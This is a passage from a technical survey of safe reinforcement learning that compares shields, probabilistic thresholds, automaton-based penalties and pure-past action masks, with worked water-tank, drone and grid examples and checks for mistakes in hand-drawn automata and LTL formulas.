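Suppose the tank contains 60 litres, the valve is open and the agent chooses *close*. The valve closes if the automaton is in "Open, free", but a post-shield keeps it open if the automaton is in "Open, 2 to go". If the agent observes only the level and the valve's position, it can't observe why the results differ. This violates the assumption of standard learning algorithms that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

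Adding the shield's state to the agent's observation restores this assumption. The environment and the shield then form an ordinary MDP, and Alshiekh and colleagues show that an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore also converges with the shield. For a post-shield, the method of choosing replacement actions must also stay fixed during training. The shield's state has two components, but an agent that already observes the tank's level needs only the state of the valve automaton, which has only a few values.

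### Shields that allow some risk

A worst-case shield may forbid nearly everything. If a strong gust of wind could always push a drone into a building, for example, the drone could never fly near one. Probabilistic shields keep the probabilities in the model and permit an action if its risk is below a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer define this risk as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a)(s′) · p(s′, h − 1),

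where the sum runs over all next states s′. The number p(s′, h − 1) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ within the remaining h − 1 steps if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. If every action exceeds the threshold, their pre-shield permits the actions with the lowest risk.

In an experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wind had a 5% chance of displacing a drone at each step. The agent learned faster and earned more reward with shield thresholds of 3% and 5% than with a threshold of zero or no shield.

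However, the threshold applies to each decision, not to the whole run. The same article gives an example in which the agent chooses four times between a harmless action A and an action B that has a 10% chance of leading to disaster. A shield with a threshold of 10% over four steps permits B every time, because the agent could still choose A afterwards. An agent that always chooses B meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

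*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of an abstraction state and an automaton state, and builds the shield from these numbers. If the number for the initial pair is at most p, the shield keeps the probability of breaking the rule during the whole run at or below p.

### Using the automaton for penalties

A shield requires a model of the environment. Without one, a designer can still run the automaton during training and use it to assign penalties. These penalties can teach the agent rules that depend on past events, but they don't guarantee safety from the first training step onward, as a shield does.

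Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, follow this approach with a method called PPO-LTL. They translate each rule into an automaton that issues a cost when the agent violates the rule. After each round of training, the program adjusts the weight λ of the cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(average cost − limit)).

The weight rises while the agent's cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. The factor α sets how fast the weight changes. The automaton never blocks an action.

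The authors tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA and in ZonesEnv, where a simulated robot moves between coloured zones. They trained each agent three times with different random seeds. The table gives means, with standard deviations for the safety measures:

| Method | Collision rate, CARLA | Share of route completed, CARLA | Wall hits, ZonesEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without rules | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 | 3.7% ± 2.1 |
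| PPO with a shield | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 0.072 | 12.0% ± 2.0 |
| PPO-LTL, strict limit | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 | 4.3% ± 3.5 |
| PPO-LTL, relaxed limit | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 | 4.7% ± 3.1 |

In CARLA, the strict version had a 45% lower collision rate than plain PPO, but the standard deviations over three training runs are large. It did far worse than plain PPO on another of the paper's measures, the number of collisions, with 154 against 8. Without the collision rule but with the others, the collision rate was still only 0.159, so it is unclear how much that rule contributed. In ZonesEnv, both versions hit walls slightly more often than plain PPO.

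A shield computed from a correct abstraction for a rule against collisions would have prevented them all. The shield in this comparison can't have had that guarantee, so its results don't count against shielding in general. Zhang and colleagues prove that PPO-LTL's training approaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where small changes to the policy bring little improvement. Such a policy may still exceed the cost limit, which applies only to an average over runs.

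*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) presents ACQL, a method that filters actions much as a shield does, but uses learned estimates instead of a computed winning region. For each automaton state, ACQL collects the transitions after which the agent can no longer complete its task. It turns them into a safety condition and computes a safety value, which measures by how much the agent satisfies or violates that condition. A neural network learns to predict the lowest safety value that will follow an action, and the agent picks the most rewarding action among those whose prediction is above zero.

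The authors compared ACQL with two other methods that use automata, on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. One imposes a penalty of 1,000 for each unsafe step, and the other ends the run at a violation. Each figure is the share of test episodes in which the agent completed the task safely, as a range over the three robots:

| Task | ACQL | Penalty | Ending the run |
|---|---|---|---|
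| Reach a goal and always avoid a region | 85–100% | 0–15% | 2.5–3.8% |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 60–97.5% | 0% | 0–2.5% |
| Visit two goals in a loop and always avoid a region | 62.5–82.5% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty method succeeded in 76% to 100% of episodes on tasks without a forbidden region, so its failures here come mainly from the safety rule. The method that ends runs also failed on most of the easier tasks, so its results are little evidence about safety. For the point mass, ACQL's 60% success rate on the second task is consistent with three training runs that always succeeded and two that never did. The experiments didn't include a shield.

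ACQL measures safety by the lowest future safety value. Replacing this with the usual discounted sum of costs reduced success on the tasks with safety rules from 75% to 5%. The researchers also trained a policy for a robot arm in simulation and ran it on a real arm in a storage cabinet.

ACQL's guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite training, and only for finitely many states and actions. During training, the predictions can be wrong, and the agent also takes random actions to explore. Even exact predictions wouldn't rule out violations in an environment with chance events, because the predictions are averages. If an action has a 90% chance of leading to a safety value of +1 and a 10% chance of leading to a violation, with a value of −1, the average is 0.8, so ACQL permits the action, while a worst-case shield would block it.

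## Can rules about the past do without the automaton?

Rules about the past can only partly replace the automaton. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a designer write, for each action, a condition on what has happened so far, and let the agent take the action only while the condition holds. The paper calls a set of such conditions a pure-past action mask. A few stored truth values then replace the automaton's state, and no program has to solve a game. But if a rule requires planning ahead, the designer has to do the planning and write the result into the conditions.

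### Conditions that look backwards

The conditions use past-time LTL, whose operators mirror "next" and "until":

- Y φ ("yesterday") is true if φ held at the previous step. At the first step of a run, the Y conditions in this section are false.
- φ S ψ ("since") is true if ψ holds now or held at some earlier step, and φ has held at every step after that.

For a cash machine, the condition for the action *pay* could be ¬returned S pin. It is true if a customer has entered a correct PIN and the machine has not returned the card since. Every customer must therefore enter a correct PIN before the machine pays. Expressing this requirement in ordinary LTL took a pattern with a restricted scope.

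The mask for the hot-water tank has two conditions, one for each action:

φ_open = level ≤ 93 ∧ (close → (Y close ∧ YY close))

φ_close = level ≥ 4 ∧ (open → (Y open ∧ YY open))

In the formulas, *open* and *close* describe the valve's current setting, and the agent chooses the next one. To leave the valve open, it chooses *open* again. The part of φ_open after the "and" means that a closed valve must have been closed for three steps before the agent may open it.

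Suppose the valve has been open for at least three steps, the agent then closes it, and the level stays near 50 litres. Step 1 in the table is the last step with the valve open:

| Step | Valve | close | Y close | YY close | May the agent choose *open* next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | false | false | false | yes, the valve stays open |
| 2 | closed | true | false | false | no |
| 3 | closed | true | true | false | no |
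| 4 | closed | true | true | true | yes |

A program can fill in each row from the current valve setting and the row above, so it no longer needs earlier rows. "Y close" copies the previous value of "close", and "YY close" copies the previous value of "Y close".

"Since" could in principle refer to a step arbitrarily long ago, but it also needs only the previous row, because of the equivalence

φ S ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Y(φ S ψ)).

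For the cash machine, ¬returned S pin is true at the current step if the customer enters a correct PIN at that step, or if the formula was true at the previous step and the machine is not returning the card now. Updating this value requires storing only one bit, however long the machine has been running.

*Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, an earlier version of the work from 2023 by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, proves by induction on formula structure that this works for every past-time formula. If two histories agree on the current propositions and on the previous truth values of all subformulas, they agree on the formula's current truth value. Each update takes time proportional to the length of the formula, regardless of the length of the history.

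### What the stored bits replace

The stored bits are an automaton state in another notation. For the tank mask, the relevant history is the valve's last three settings, which have eight combinations. The mask rules out two of these, *open, close, open* and *close, open, close*. After three steps, the remaining six correspond exactly to the six states of the hand-built valve automaton, which record the current setting and the remaining waiting time. For this rule, the mask saves only the work of drawing the states.

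The notation saves more when the automaton has many states. To know whether p held exactly ten steps ago, a program has to keep the last ten values of p. These ten bits have 1,024 combinations, which is also the number of safe states in the smallest automaton for "whenever p holds, q holds exactly ten steps later". The program updates the ten bits without writing out the 1,024 states or the transitions between them.

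Whether learning becomes easier depends on the algorithm. A neural network can take the ten bits as ten extra inputs, but an algorithm that keeps a separate table entry for every state may still need up to 1,024 entries for each environment state. Varricchione and colleagues note that the number of features grows linearly with the size of the mask's formulas, while the number of states grows exponentially at worst.

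They contrast this single exponential with the double exponential for a shield translated from LTL. The comparison holds for formulas of equal length, but a past-time formula may have to be much longer than an LTL formula for the same rule. An example is the rule about k-bit codes, under which an agent must send an unused code after a signal. The length of its LTL formula grows with k², and its deterministic automaton needs at least 2^(2^k) states. A mask with m subformulas can distinguish at most 2^m histories, so an equivalent mask needs at least 2^k subformulas, which is 1,024 for 10-bit codes and more than a million for 20-bit codes. For this rule, the mask avoids the second exponential in the translation only because the designer has to write an exponentially longer formula.

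In the slides for her talk *Pure Past Action Masking*, Alechina (2023) acknowledges that a mask corresponding to an LTL rule can be very large. The single exponential is an advantage only for rules that can be stated briefly in terms of the past.

### What the theorems guarantee

*Pure-Past Action Masking* proves in its first theorem that an agent doesn't need to remember the whole history to learn a policy that is optimal among all those that obey the mask. The proof pairs each environment state with the current truth values of all the mask's subformulas. These values determine which actions the mask permits, so an agent that sees the pair has the same choices as one that remembers the whole history. The rewards are also the same, so an optimal policy for the pairs is optimal among all policies that obey the mask.

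The theorem compares only policies that obey the mask, so it does not rule out a mask that is too strict. If a designer forbids opening the valve above 50 litres, the agent can learn the best policy under that limit and still miss better policies that are also safe.

The second theorem is that every shield translated from LTL has a mask that permits exactly the same actions. The proof relies on a 1986 result by Lenore Zuck, who showed how to construct, for each state of a counter-free automaton, a past-time formula that is true after exactly the histories that lead to that state. Her result applies because automata translated from LTL are counter-free, which means they cannot count in cycles, as in "every second step". The condition for an action consists of the descriptions of every situation in which the shield's table permits that action, joined with "or".

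This construction starts from a finished shield, so someone has already written the abstraction, formed the product and solved the game. The mask copies the result. The mask's propositions include the current state of the abstraction, so a program that runs the mask still has to track that state. The theorem establishes what masks can express, but it doesn't give designers an easier way to find the right conditions.

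Masks can also express rules that some shields can't. Varricchione and colleagues define safety LTL with only X and G as temporal operators, and no such formula expresses "no payment before the first PIN". In a mask, the condition for *pay* is true S pin, "a correct PIN has occurred at some point". But a hand-built automaton that alternates between two states isn't counter-free, so a mask can reproduce it only with an extra proposition that marks every second step.

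### Two experiments

In *CocktailParty*, a robot on a 5 by 5 grid serves drinks and snacks to four guests. Each guest should get one drink and one snack, and children must not get alcohol. The robot can't tell children from adults and doesn't remember whom it has served. The mask has its own propositions for these facts and restricts only the action *serve*.

Varricchione and colleagues compared the mask with a restraining bolt, an earlier method that changes the agent's rewards according to temporal-logic formulas but doesn't block any actions. Both agents trained with the same algorithm, n-step Sarsa, in 10 runs of 4,000 episodes each. The agent with the restraining bolt violated the rules a median of 164.5 times, while the agent with the mask never violated them. The masked agent also earned a higher median reward and learned to complete all four serving tasks sooner. The researchers think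 it learned faster because it had fewer actions to try.

*BoatRace* tests whether a mask can close a loophole in the reward. A boat should sail clockwise around a track with four checkpoints. Each step costs 1 point, and reaching a checkpoint in the clockwise direction earns 3. Stepping back and forth at a single checkpoint therefore earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps, without any progress around the track. The mask permits each direction of travel only after the right checkpoints. For example, the condition for moving west is

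¬(north ∨ west) S (south ∨ east),

which is true when the last checkpoint was the southern or the eastern one.

The researchers trained agents with Q-learning in 10 runs of 200,000 steps and scored them by clockwise moves minus counter-clockwise moves. The agent with the mask reached the maximum of 100. Without the mask, the agent scored 0 because it moved back and forth. The difference isn't surprising, since the mask rules out every counter-clockwise move and the agent only had to learn to keep moving.

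Neither experiment requires planning ahead. Serving beer to a child is itself the violation, and until then the robot can always do something else. Neither experiment includes a shield either. The authors left out their water tank results because, they say, the mask and the shield constrain the agent in the same way, so agents trained with either one learn the same policies.

### A dead end at 95 litres

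A shield obtains the limits of 93 and 4 litres by solving the safety game, whereas the designer of a mask has to work them out beforehand. *Preemptive Restraining Bolts* reports that "analyzing the scenario" made it clear that the agent should open the valve only at 93 litres or less and close it only at 4 or more. If the inflow could rise so that the level gained 3 litres per second instead of 2, a designer using a shield would change the abstraction and run the program again, while one using a mask would have to work out the new limits by hand.

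Hand-derived limits can be correct and still end up in the wrong place in a formula. The following calculation applies the two printed conditions to a valve that has been closed for at least three seconds. At 93 litres, the agent opens it, and the level rises by the maximum of 2 litres:

| Valve | Level | *open* | *close* |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed for three seconds or more | 93 | permitted | permitted |
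| open for one second | 95 | blocked, because 95 > 93 | blocked, because the valve has been open for only one second |

No action remains, although the tank is not in danger. Leaving the valve open for the two remaining seconds brings the level to at most 99. The mask blocks this action, the only safe one, because it applies the same rule to keeping the valve open as to opening it.

With levels measured in whole litres, the agent can reach six such dead ends once a run is under way. Four occur at 94 or 95 litres when the valve has been open for one or two seconds. The other two occur at 3 litres when the valve has been closed for one or two seconds. Opening the valve at any level from 90 to 93 litres, or closing it at 4 or 5 litres, can lead to a dead end.

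A different limit wouldn't solve the problem. If the same limit applies to opening the valve and to keeping it open, an agent that opens it exactly at the limit can still be above the limit one second later.

Varricchione and colleagues assume that at least one action is available after every possible history. Their tank conditions violate this assumption, so the theorem about optimal policies doesn't cover the example as printed. The same conditions appear in the 2023 version, which describes only the actions *open* and *close* and notes that repeating the current setting changes nothing. Their conference poster also applies the upper limit to the action *open*, whatever the valve's current setting.

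The paper gives no results for the tank, so no published result shows an agent getting stuck. The paper's code includes a version of the tank, but its conditions may differ from the printed ones. The printed *BoatRace* conditions, at least, are incomplete. Before the boat reaches a checkpoint, every "since" condition is false and the mask blocks all four moves, so the program has to mark a checkpoint as visited at the start.

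### Separate limits for switching and continuing

To repair the mask, one can apply the limits 93 and 4 only when the agent changes the valve's setting, and use wider limits when it keeps the setting:

φ_open = (open → level ≤ 97) ∧ (close → (level ≤ 93 ∧ Y close ∧ YY close))

φ_close = (close → level ≥ 2) ∧ (open → (level ≥ 4 ∧ Y open ∧ YY open))

The limits of 97 and 2 are the ones the shield applies when the agent keeps the current setting.

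If the agent now opens the valve at 93 litres, the level is at most 95 after one second and at most 97 after two, so *open* stays available. The repaired mask permits the same actions as the shield in all 585 combinations of valve state and level in the winning region, so the agent always has at least one permitted action in that region.

Y close and Y open are both false at the first step of a run, so the mask treats the valve as if the agent had just switched it. If a run starts with the valve open at 98 litres, no action is available. Starting between 3 and 95 litres avoids this. The LTL formula for the tank makes the opposite error and doesn't count a switch at the first step. To make the mask behave like the LTL formula, a designer can replace each Y φ with ¬Y¬φ, which is true at the first step and equivalent to Y φ at every later step.

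Checking a mask for dead ends takes the same information as building a shield. A program has to check that, in every state the agent can reach, each permitted action leads to a state with another permitted action, whatever the environment does. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states this condition explicitly and calls a shield that meets it "non-blocking". A shield computed from the winning region meets it automatically. The designer of a hand-written mask needs an abstraction to run the check, even though the mask itself doesn't use one.

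### Several agents and continuous actions

With several agents, the designer also has to decide which one gives way. The Utrecht thesis *Pure Past Action Masking for Safe Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* first builds a central mask for joint actions and then splits it into one mask per agent, so that the agents don't have to communicate. It proves that the individual masks preserve the central mask's safety guarantees. However, they can also block actions that would have been safe. Suppose two robots may each cross a narrow bridge, but not at the same time. If they choose independently, at least one of their masks has to block crossing at any given moment, even when the other robot isn't going to use the bridge.

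The set of permitted actions is harder to describe when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) develops masks for this case and reports that they can help the learning algorithm PPO learn faster and end with a better policy. It assumes that the permitted set is available, but notes that obtaining it can be a major challenge, especially if it differs from state to state. For the water tank, the challenge is finding the limits.

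### Past-time rules with a computed shield

Varricchione and colleagues recommend masks when a safety rule translates readily into conditions on individual actions, or when no abstraction is available. They recommend shields when the rule restricts how the system may develop in the future. A designer with an abstraction can also combine the two, by using past-time LTL for the rule and leaving the conditions on actions to the game. For closing the valve, the rule would be

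G((close ∧ Y open) → (YY open ∧ YYY open)).

The formula means that whenever the valve has just closed, it must have been open for the three preceding steps. The formula contains no water levels. A program can turn its subformulas into the states of a deterministic automaton, with at most a single exponential increase in size, and do the same with the formula for the opposite switch. The program then adds the limits for an empty and an overflowing tank and solves the game, which gives the values 93, 4, 97 and 2.

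## Which route works better in a small environment?

In a small environment, a program can turn either a drawn automaton or a formula into a shield within seconds. If both describe the same rule, minimising them gives the same automaton, so the shields permit the same actions and neither route gives the agent an advantage in training. The routes differ in the work the designer has to do and the mistakes that tend to come with it.

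### The 2018 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues, whose preprint from 2017 appeared at a conference in 2018, tested shields in five small environments on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory:

| Environment | Rules | Learning algorithm | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9 grid with four bombs | Don't crash into walls; stay on a bomb for at most two consecutive steps | Q-learning with a table | 2 seconds |
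| 15 by 9 grid with an opponent circling the centre | Don't crash into walls or the opponent | Q-learning with a table | 0.6 seconds |
| Car driving around a block | Don't crash into walls | DQN | 2 seconds |
| *Seaquest* | Surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface without divers while there is enough oxygen | DQN | not given |
| Hot-water tank | Never run dry or overflow; keep each valve setting for three seconds | Q-learning and Sarsa | under 1 second |

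In the grids, the robot earned a reward for visiting the coloured regions in the right order and a penalty for breaking a rule. Only robots without a shield had episodes with a negative total reward, and the shielded robots tended to learn faster. Part of the reason is that when the shield replaces a proposed action, the learning program updates its estimates for both actions. If the robot ranks three actions, the program can update up to four estimates in one step.

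Details of the set-up affected the outcome. In the larger grid, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrected proposals found the optimal path. In the smaller grid, an unshielded robot with a large penalty never reached the maximum reward, but the shielded robot and an unshielded robot without the large penalty both did.

The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's performance. All the tank agents found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so in much less time.

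These experiments can't show which route is better, because the paper doesn't compare them on the same rule. It presents the two grid rules in English and as automata, with no formula. For the tank, it gives an LTL formula and the automaton translated from it. The rules for the car and *Seaquest* appear only in English.

### Drones, wind and risk thresholds

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports two newer demonstrations, both with a delivery drone in a grid. The drone learned using a version of PPO that accepts a list of forbidden actions, with the default settings of a standard library. It gained reward for reaching its destination and lost reward for each violation and each step.

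In the first demonstration, a second drone shares the airspace. The shield's model treats it as an adversary that tries to collide, so the guarantee holds however the second drone behaves. The shielded drone did not collide in any of the five training runs, while the unshielded one took far longer to reach a similar reward.

The second demonstration replaces the adversary with wind, which has a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each step. A probabilistic shield applies its threshold to the risk of hitting a building within the next 20 steps. The limit is necessary because, over unlimited time, even a very rare accident becomes almost certain. A designer can choose the limit to match the length of the mission or the battery life.

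As a simplified example of the threshold's effect, suppose that even the safest action in a cell next to a building has a 5% chance of ending in a collision, and that the drone is out of danger afterwards. Entering that cell then carries a 5% risk, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 permits it, while a shield with a threshold of 0.03 or 0 forbids it. If the drone passes one cell further out, a collision takes two gusts, one that pushes the drone into the cell next to the building and one that pushes it into the building. The risk is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which a threshold of 0.03 permits and a threshold of 0 still forbids.

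The paths the drones learned fit this pattern. Without a shield, the drone took the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly more distance. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way around them, which lowered its final reward. Fewer violations occurred during training when the threshold was lower.

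Pranger and Könighofer found a similar effect in a grid where the agent has a 10% chance of slipping sideways near lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agent earned a high reward early in training and slipped into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell in throughout training. In another grid, an adversary patrols a fixed route, though in the shield's model it may try to catch the agent. With a threshold of 0, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to evade the adversary.

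The threshold changes which actions the shield permits, but it doesn't change the automaton. Pranger and Könighofer's program computes all the risks once and applies the threshold afterwards, so a designer can try several thresholds without recalculating them. The rules in these demonstrations are also invariants, such as "never hit a building". The designer writes the same condition by either route, so even a direct comparison on these tasks would reveal little about which works better.

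### Computing time and human effort

The smaller grid of Alshiekh and colleagues has at most 81 positions for the robot, and the bomb rule needs three safe states, so a program has at most 243 combinations to check. In the larger grid, the robot and the opponent have at most 135 positions each, or 18,225 pairs. Games of this size are easy to solve, and translating the bomb formula adds only a few rewriting steps, which fit in a four-row table. The program does all this only once, before training, so the designer would hardly notice even if one route took ten times as long as the other.

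The designer's own work takes longer, but much of it is the same for both routes. Pranger and Könighofer name two barriers to using shields in ordinary reinforcement learning. Tools for computing shields were hard to connect to the Python programs most researchers use, and modelling the environment takes expertise in specialised languages such as PRISM. A designer needs that model whether they build the safety automaton directly or translate it from a formula.

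Their Python library, tempestpy, removes much of this work for simple grids. One command generates the PRISM model, a second step computes the shield, and a third attaches it to the training program. In their examples, the safety property only has to identify the unsafe states, such as those where the agent is in the lava. For the bomb rule, a designer could add a counter of consecutive steps on bombs to the model and mark the states where it reaches three as unsafe. Such a counter is a hand-built automaton in another notation, so direct construction may be more convenient with this kind of tool.

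### Mistakes in drawings and in formulas

Designers who draw automata mostly make mistakes in individual transitions. They may forget one, which some programs treat as a violation and others handle by staying in the current state. They may also miscount, for example by having the automaton enter the error state on the fourth consecutive step on a bomb instead of the third.

The tutorial by Goodall and colleagues contains a slip of this kind. It combines the automaton for G(a → X b), "whenever a holds, b must hold at the next step", with a small MDP. The initial environment state s₁ has the label {a, b}, so the automaton moves from q₀ to q₁ when it reads this label. The slides correctly give the initial product state as (s₁, q₁), but the diagram two slides later shows it as (s₁, q₀). The transitions in the diagram are correct.

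The same mistake would matter in a program. From s₁, the environment has a 30% chance of moving to s₃, whose label is {a}. An automaton in q₁ moves to the error state because the missing b breaks the rule. An automaton still in q₀ would treat this a as the first one and not detect the violation. Designers can make this mistake by either route, because it occurs when they combine the automaton with the environment.

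Mistakes in formulas usually affect the rule at every step. A missing G limits the rule to the start of the run, and a misplaced X can shorten the waiting time for the tank's valve from three seconds to two. An X can also be missing altogether. The correct rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

Without the first X, the condition before the arrow becomes *open ∧ close*. The valve is never open and closed during the same step, so this condition is never true and the implication holds vacuously, whatever the valve does. The agent can close the valve and reopen it one second later without the monitor reporting a violation.

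Such errors also occur in published data. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) examined four datasets for testing translation from English into temporal logic. They removed 18 sentence-formula pairs, 5.7% of the total, in which the formula was wrong, was always true or always false, or had a different meaning on finite traces.

A vacuous formula does more damage than a single wrong transition, but it is easier to find because the first test with a forbidden trace reveals it. A wrong transition may cause an error only after a particular sequence of steps that no one thinks to test.

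### Three quick checks

The easiest check is to run the automaton on a few traces whose correct verdict the designer knows. Traces at the limit and one step beyond it are the most useful. Three are a reasonable start for the bomb rule in its stricter reading, which allows at most two consecutive labels with b:

| Trace | Correct verdict | Mistakes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| {b} {b} ∅ | allowed | The limit is too low. |
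| ∅ {b} {b} {b} | violation | The limit is too high, or the formula lacks its G. |
| {b} ∅ {b} ∅ {b} | allowed | The automaton counts all steps on bombs, not just consecutive ones. |

The second trace starts with a step off the bombs so that it can reveal a missing G. Without the G, the formula still rejects three steps on a bomb at the start of a run, so the trace {b} {b} {b} would not expose the mistake. A rule with several parts needs at least one forbidden trace for each part, or a vacuous part may go unnoticed.

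Another check is to minimise the automaton and inspect its states and transitions. The bomb rule should have three safe states. The looser reading, which doesn't count the step of arrival, has four. The formula without its G also has four, so telling the two mistakes apart requires looking at the transitions. Without the G, the automaton enters a safe state it can never leave as soon as the robot spends one step off the bombs, and it then permits everything. A permanent safe state is a warning sign in a rule that is supposed to apply throughout the run, but it is correct in the cash-machine rule ¬pay W pin, which doesn't restrict payments after the first correct PIN.

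For the vacuous valve formula, this check works only if the program is given the constraint that *open* and *close* cannot both be true. Otherwise the automaton contains transitions for labels with both propositions and appears able to detect violations. Writing *close* as ¬open avoids this problem because the condition becomes open ∧ ¬open, which the translation program can simplify to false, and that part of the rule visibly disappears.

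The designer can also solve the safety game and check whether the agent has a safe action at the start. If it does, the designer doesn't need to search further for dead ends, because Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves the agent at least one action.

This check catches rules that are far too strict. Suppose the designer confuses the two settings and writes

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

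The valve must now reopen one second after closing, and the other half of the tank rule requires it to stay open for at least three seconds. In the worst case, each cycle adds 6 litres and drains none, so the tank eventually overflows. A valve that starts closed can't stay closed forever, because the tank would run dry. The game therefore has no winning states.

A designer who uses tempestpy has to check for this result deliberately, because its pre-shield falls back on the least risky actions and training continues even when a rule is impossible to satisfy. Mistakes that make a rule too lenient also pass this check, since they only increase the number of actions that count as safe.

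### Searching for a trace on which two automata differ

A more thorough check is to build an automaton for the rule by each route and have a program search for a trace on which the two differ. For the bomb rule, for example, the translated automaton has an error state and the states 0, 1 and 2, which represent the number of consecutive steps the robot has just spent on bombs. A step off the bombs always leads back to 0.

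Suppose the designer draws the same states but makes an off-by-one error in one transition. When the robot leaves the bombs after two steps, the automaton goes from state 2 to state 1 instead of state 0. It still has the right number of states and gives the correct verdict on all three test traces. The robot also has a safe action at the start in any grid where it can stay off the bombs.

To find the error, the program runs both automata on the same labels and records every pair of states they reach. It starts with the pair (0, 0), tries both labels, and explores shorter traces before longer ones:

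| Translated, drawn | Shortest trace to this pair | Next pair after ∅ | Next pair after {b} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | none | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | {b} | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| 2, 2 | {b} {b} | **0, 1** | error, error |
| 0, 1 | {b} {b} ∅ | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| 1, 2 | {b} {b} ∅ {b} | 0, 1 | **2, error** |

The automata first diverge at the pair (0, 1), but their verdicts do not differ until two steps later. The shortest trace on which they differ is {b} {b} ∅ {b} {b}, where the robot spends two steps on bombs, one step off them and two more on them. It never spends three steps in a row on a bomb, so the rule permits the trace, but the drawn automaton wrongly reports a violation.

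This error would be hard to notice during training. A shield built from the faulty automaton blocks some safe moves but permits no violations, so none appear in the log. The only effect might be that the robot learns a slightly longer path than necessary.

After the designer corrects the transition, the program finds only four pairs: (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (error, error). No trace can lead to a different pair, so the two automata agree on every possible trace, which no set of test traces could establish.

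When the automata disagree, someone still has to decide which one is right, and the disagreement may come from an ambiguous English sentence. Saha and colleagues give the example "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places. A trace that visits AP2 briefly before AP1 satisfies one reading and violates the other. In two of their datasets, they removed 60 pairs (about 31%) because a strict and a less strict reading of the order of events led to different formulas.

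In their system, several language models translate the same text, and a program converts their formulas into automata. For each formula, the program then automatically finds traces that only this formula permits and traces that it excludes but others permit. Another component checks these traces against the text and returns the results to the models, which revise their formulas until the formulas converge or the models reach a maximum number of rounds. On unambiguous test sentences, the system scored 8 to 18 percentage points higher than the best earlier one.

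How often the models disagree depends heavily on the text. In a dataset with an average of 9 words per entry, formulas from four generators were equivalent for 86.7% of the entries. For sections of Virginia's driving law, which averaged 273 words, the figure was 25%. A sentence like the bomb rule is closer to the first group, so several models may well agree on it, but they can still agree on the wrong reading. A designer who builds both automata can likewise make the same misreading twice, so the check works best when different people build them.

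### Missing evidence on error rates

A search found no studies that directly compare the two routes. The closest is *STL* (2023), a user study that presented the same formulas in several different forms. Participants judged whether every trajectory that meets a specification achieves a desired outcome. The study included people without training in formal methods because most robot users won't have any. It tested how well people judge a finished specification, but not how many mistakes they make when they write a formula or draw an automaton.

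*ViSpec* (Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos, 2015) suggests that drawing can help people who don't know temporal logic. It presents a graphical tool that translates diagrams into metric temporal logic, a relative of LTL with explicit time limits. Both students and participants from industry used the tool to specify requirements with high accuracy. The study combines drawing with automatic translation, so it doesn't compare the two.

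The surveys by Greenman and colleagues show that people often write wrong LTL formulas, but without comparable figures for hand-drawn automata, they don't show that drawing the automaton directly is more reliable.

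## What changes when the environment or the rule set grows?

An environment can gain states, a designer can add rules, and a single rule can cover a longer stretch of time. Each kind of growth affects the formula, the automaton and the safety game differently:

| What grows | Formula | Automaton that reads labels | List of unsafe environment states | Safety game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment states | unchanged | unchanged | longer | larger |
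| Number of rules | one more part per rule | states can multiply | longer, and rules with memory need the history as well | can grow by the same factor as the automaton |
| Delays inside a rule | usually longer | more states, sometimes exponentially many | longer, because it has to cover more histories | can grow by the same factor as the automaton |

The last column is the same for both routes.

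### More environment states

The 9 by 9 grid with four bombs has at most 243 combinations of cell and automaton state, and a 90 by 90 grid has up to 24,300. The formula and the automaton stay the same because both refer only to the proposition b. The program that computes b has a larger map to check.

Many of these combinations never occur. If the automaton has already read the label of the robot's current cell, its count is 0 on a cell without a bomb and 1 or 2 on a bomb. The robot can then safely reach at most 77 + 4 × 2 = 85 combinations in the small grid.

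Adding robots increases the number of states much faster than enlarging the grid. In the 15 by 9 grid, two robots that can stand anywhere have 18,225 joint positions, three have about 2.5 million and four have 332 million. For any number of robots, the rule that no two may share a cell is G(¬collision), and its automaton has one safe state. By contrast, a list of the forbidden joint positions grows from 135 entries for two robots to 54,405 for three.

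A designer can write a condition instead of such a list, so solving the game usually takes the most time, and it takes equally long whether the automaton is translated or built directly. As the environment grows, the choice between the two therefore matters less for the total computing time.

### More rules

Suppose an agent controls ten pumps, none of which may run for more than two steps in a row. Each pump's rule has the same form as the stricter bomb rule, with three safe states. Each pump may have been running for zero, one or two steps regardless of the others, so an automaton for all ten rules needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 safe states. With 1,024 possible labels, its full transition table has more than 60 million entries.

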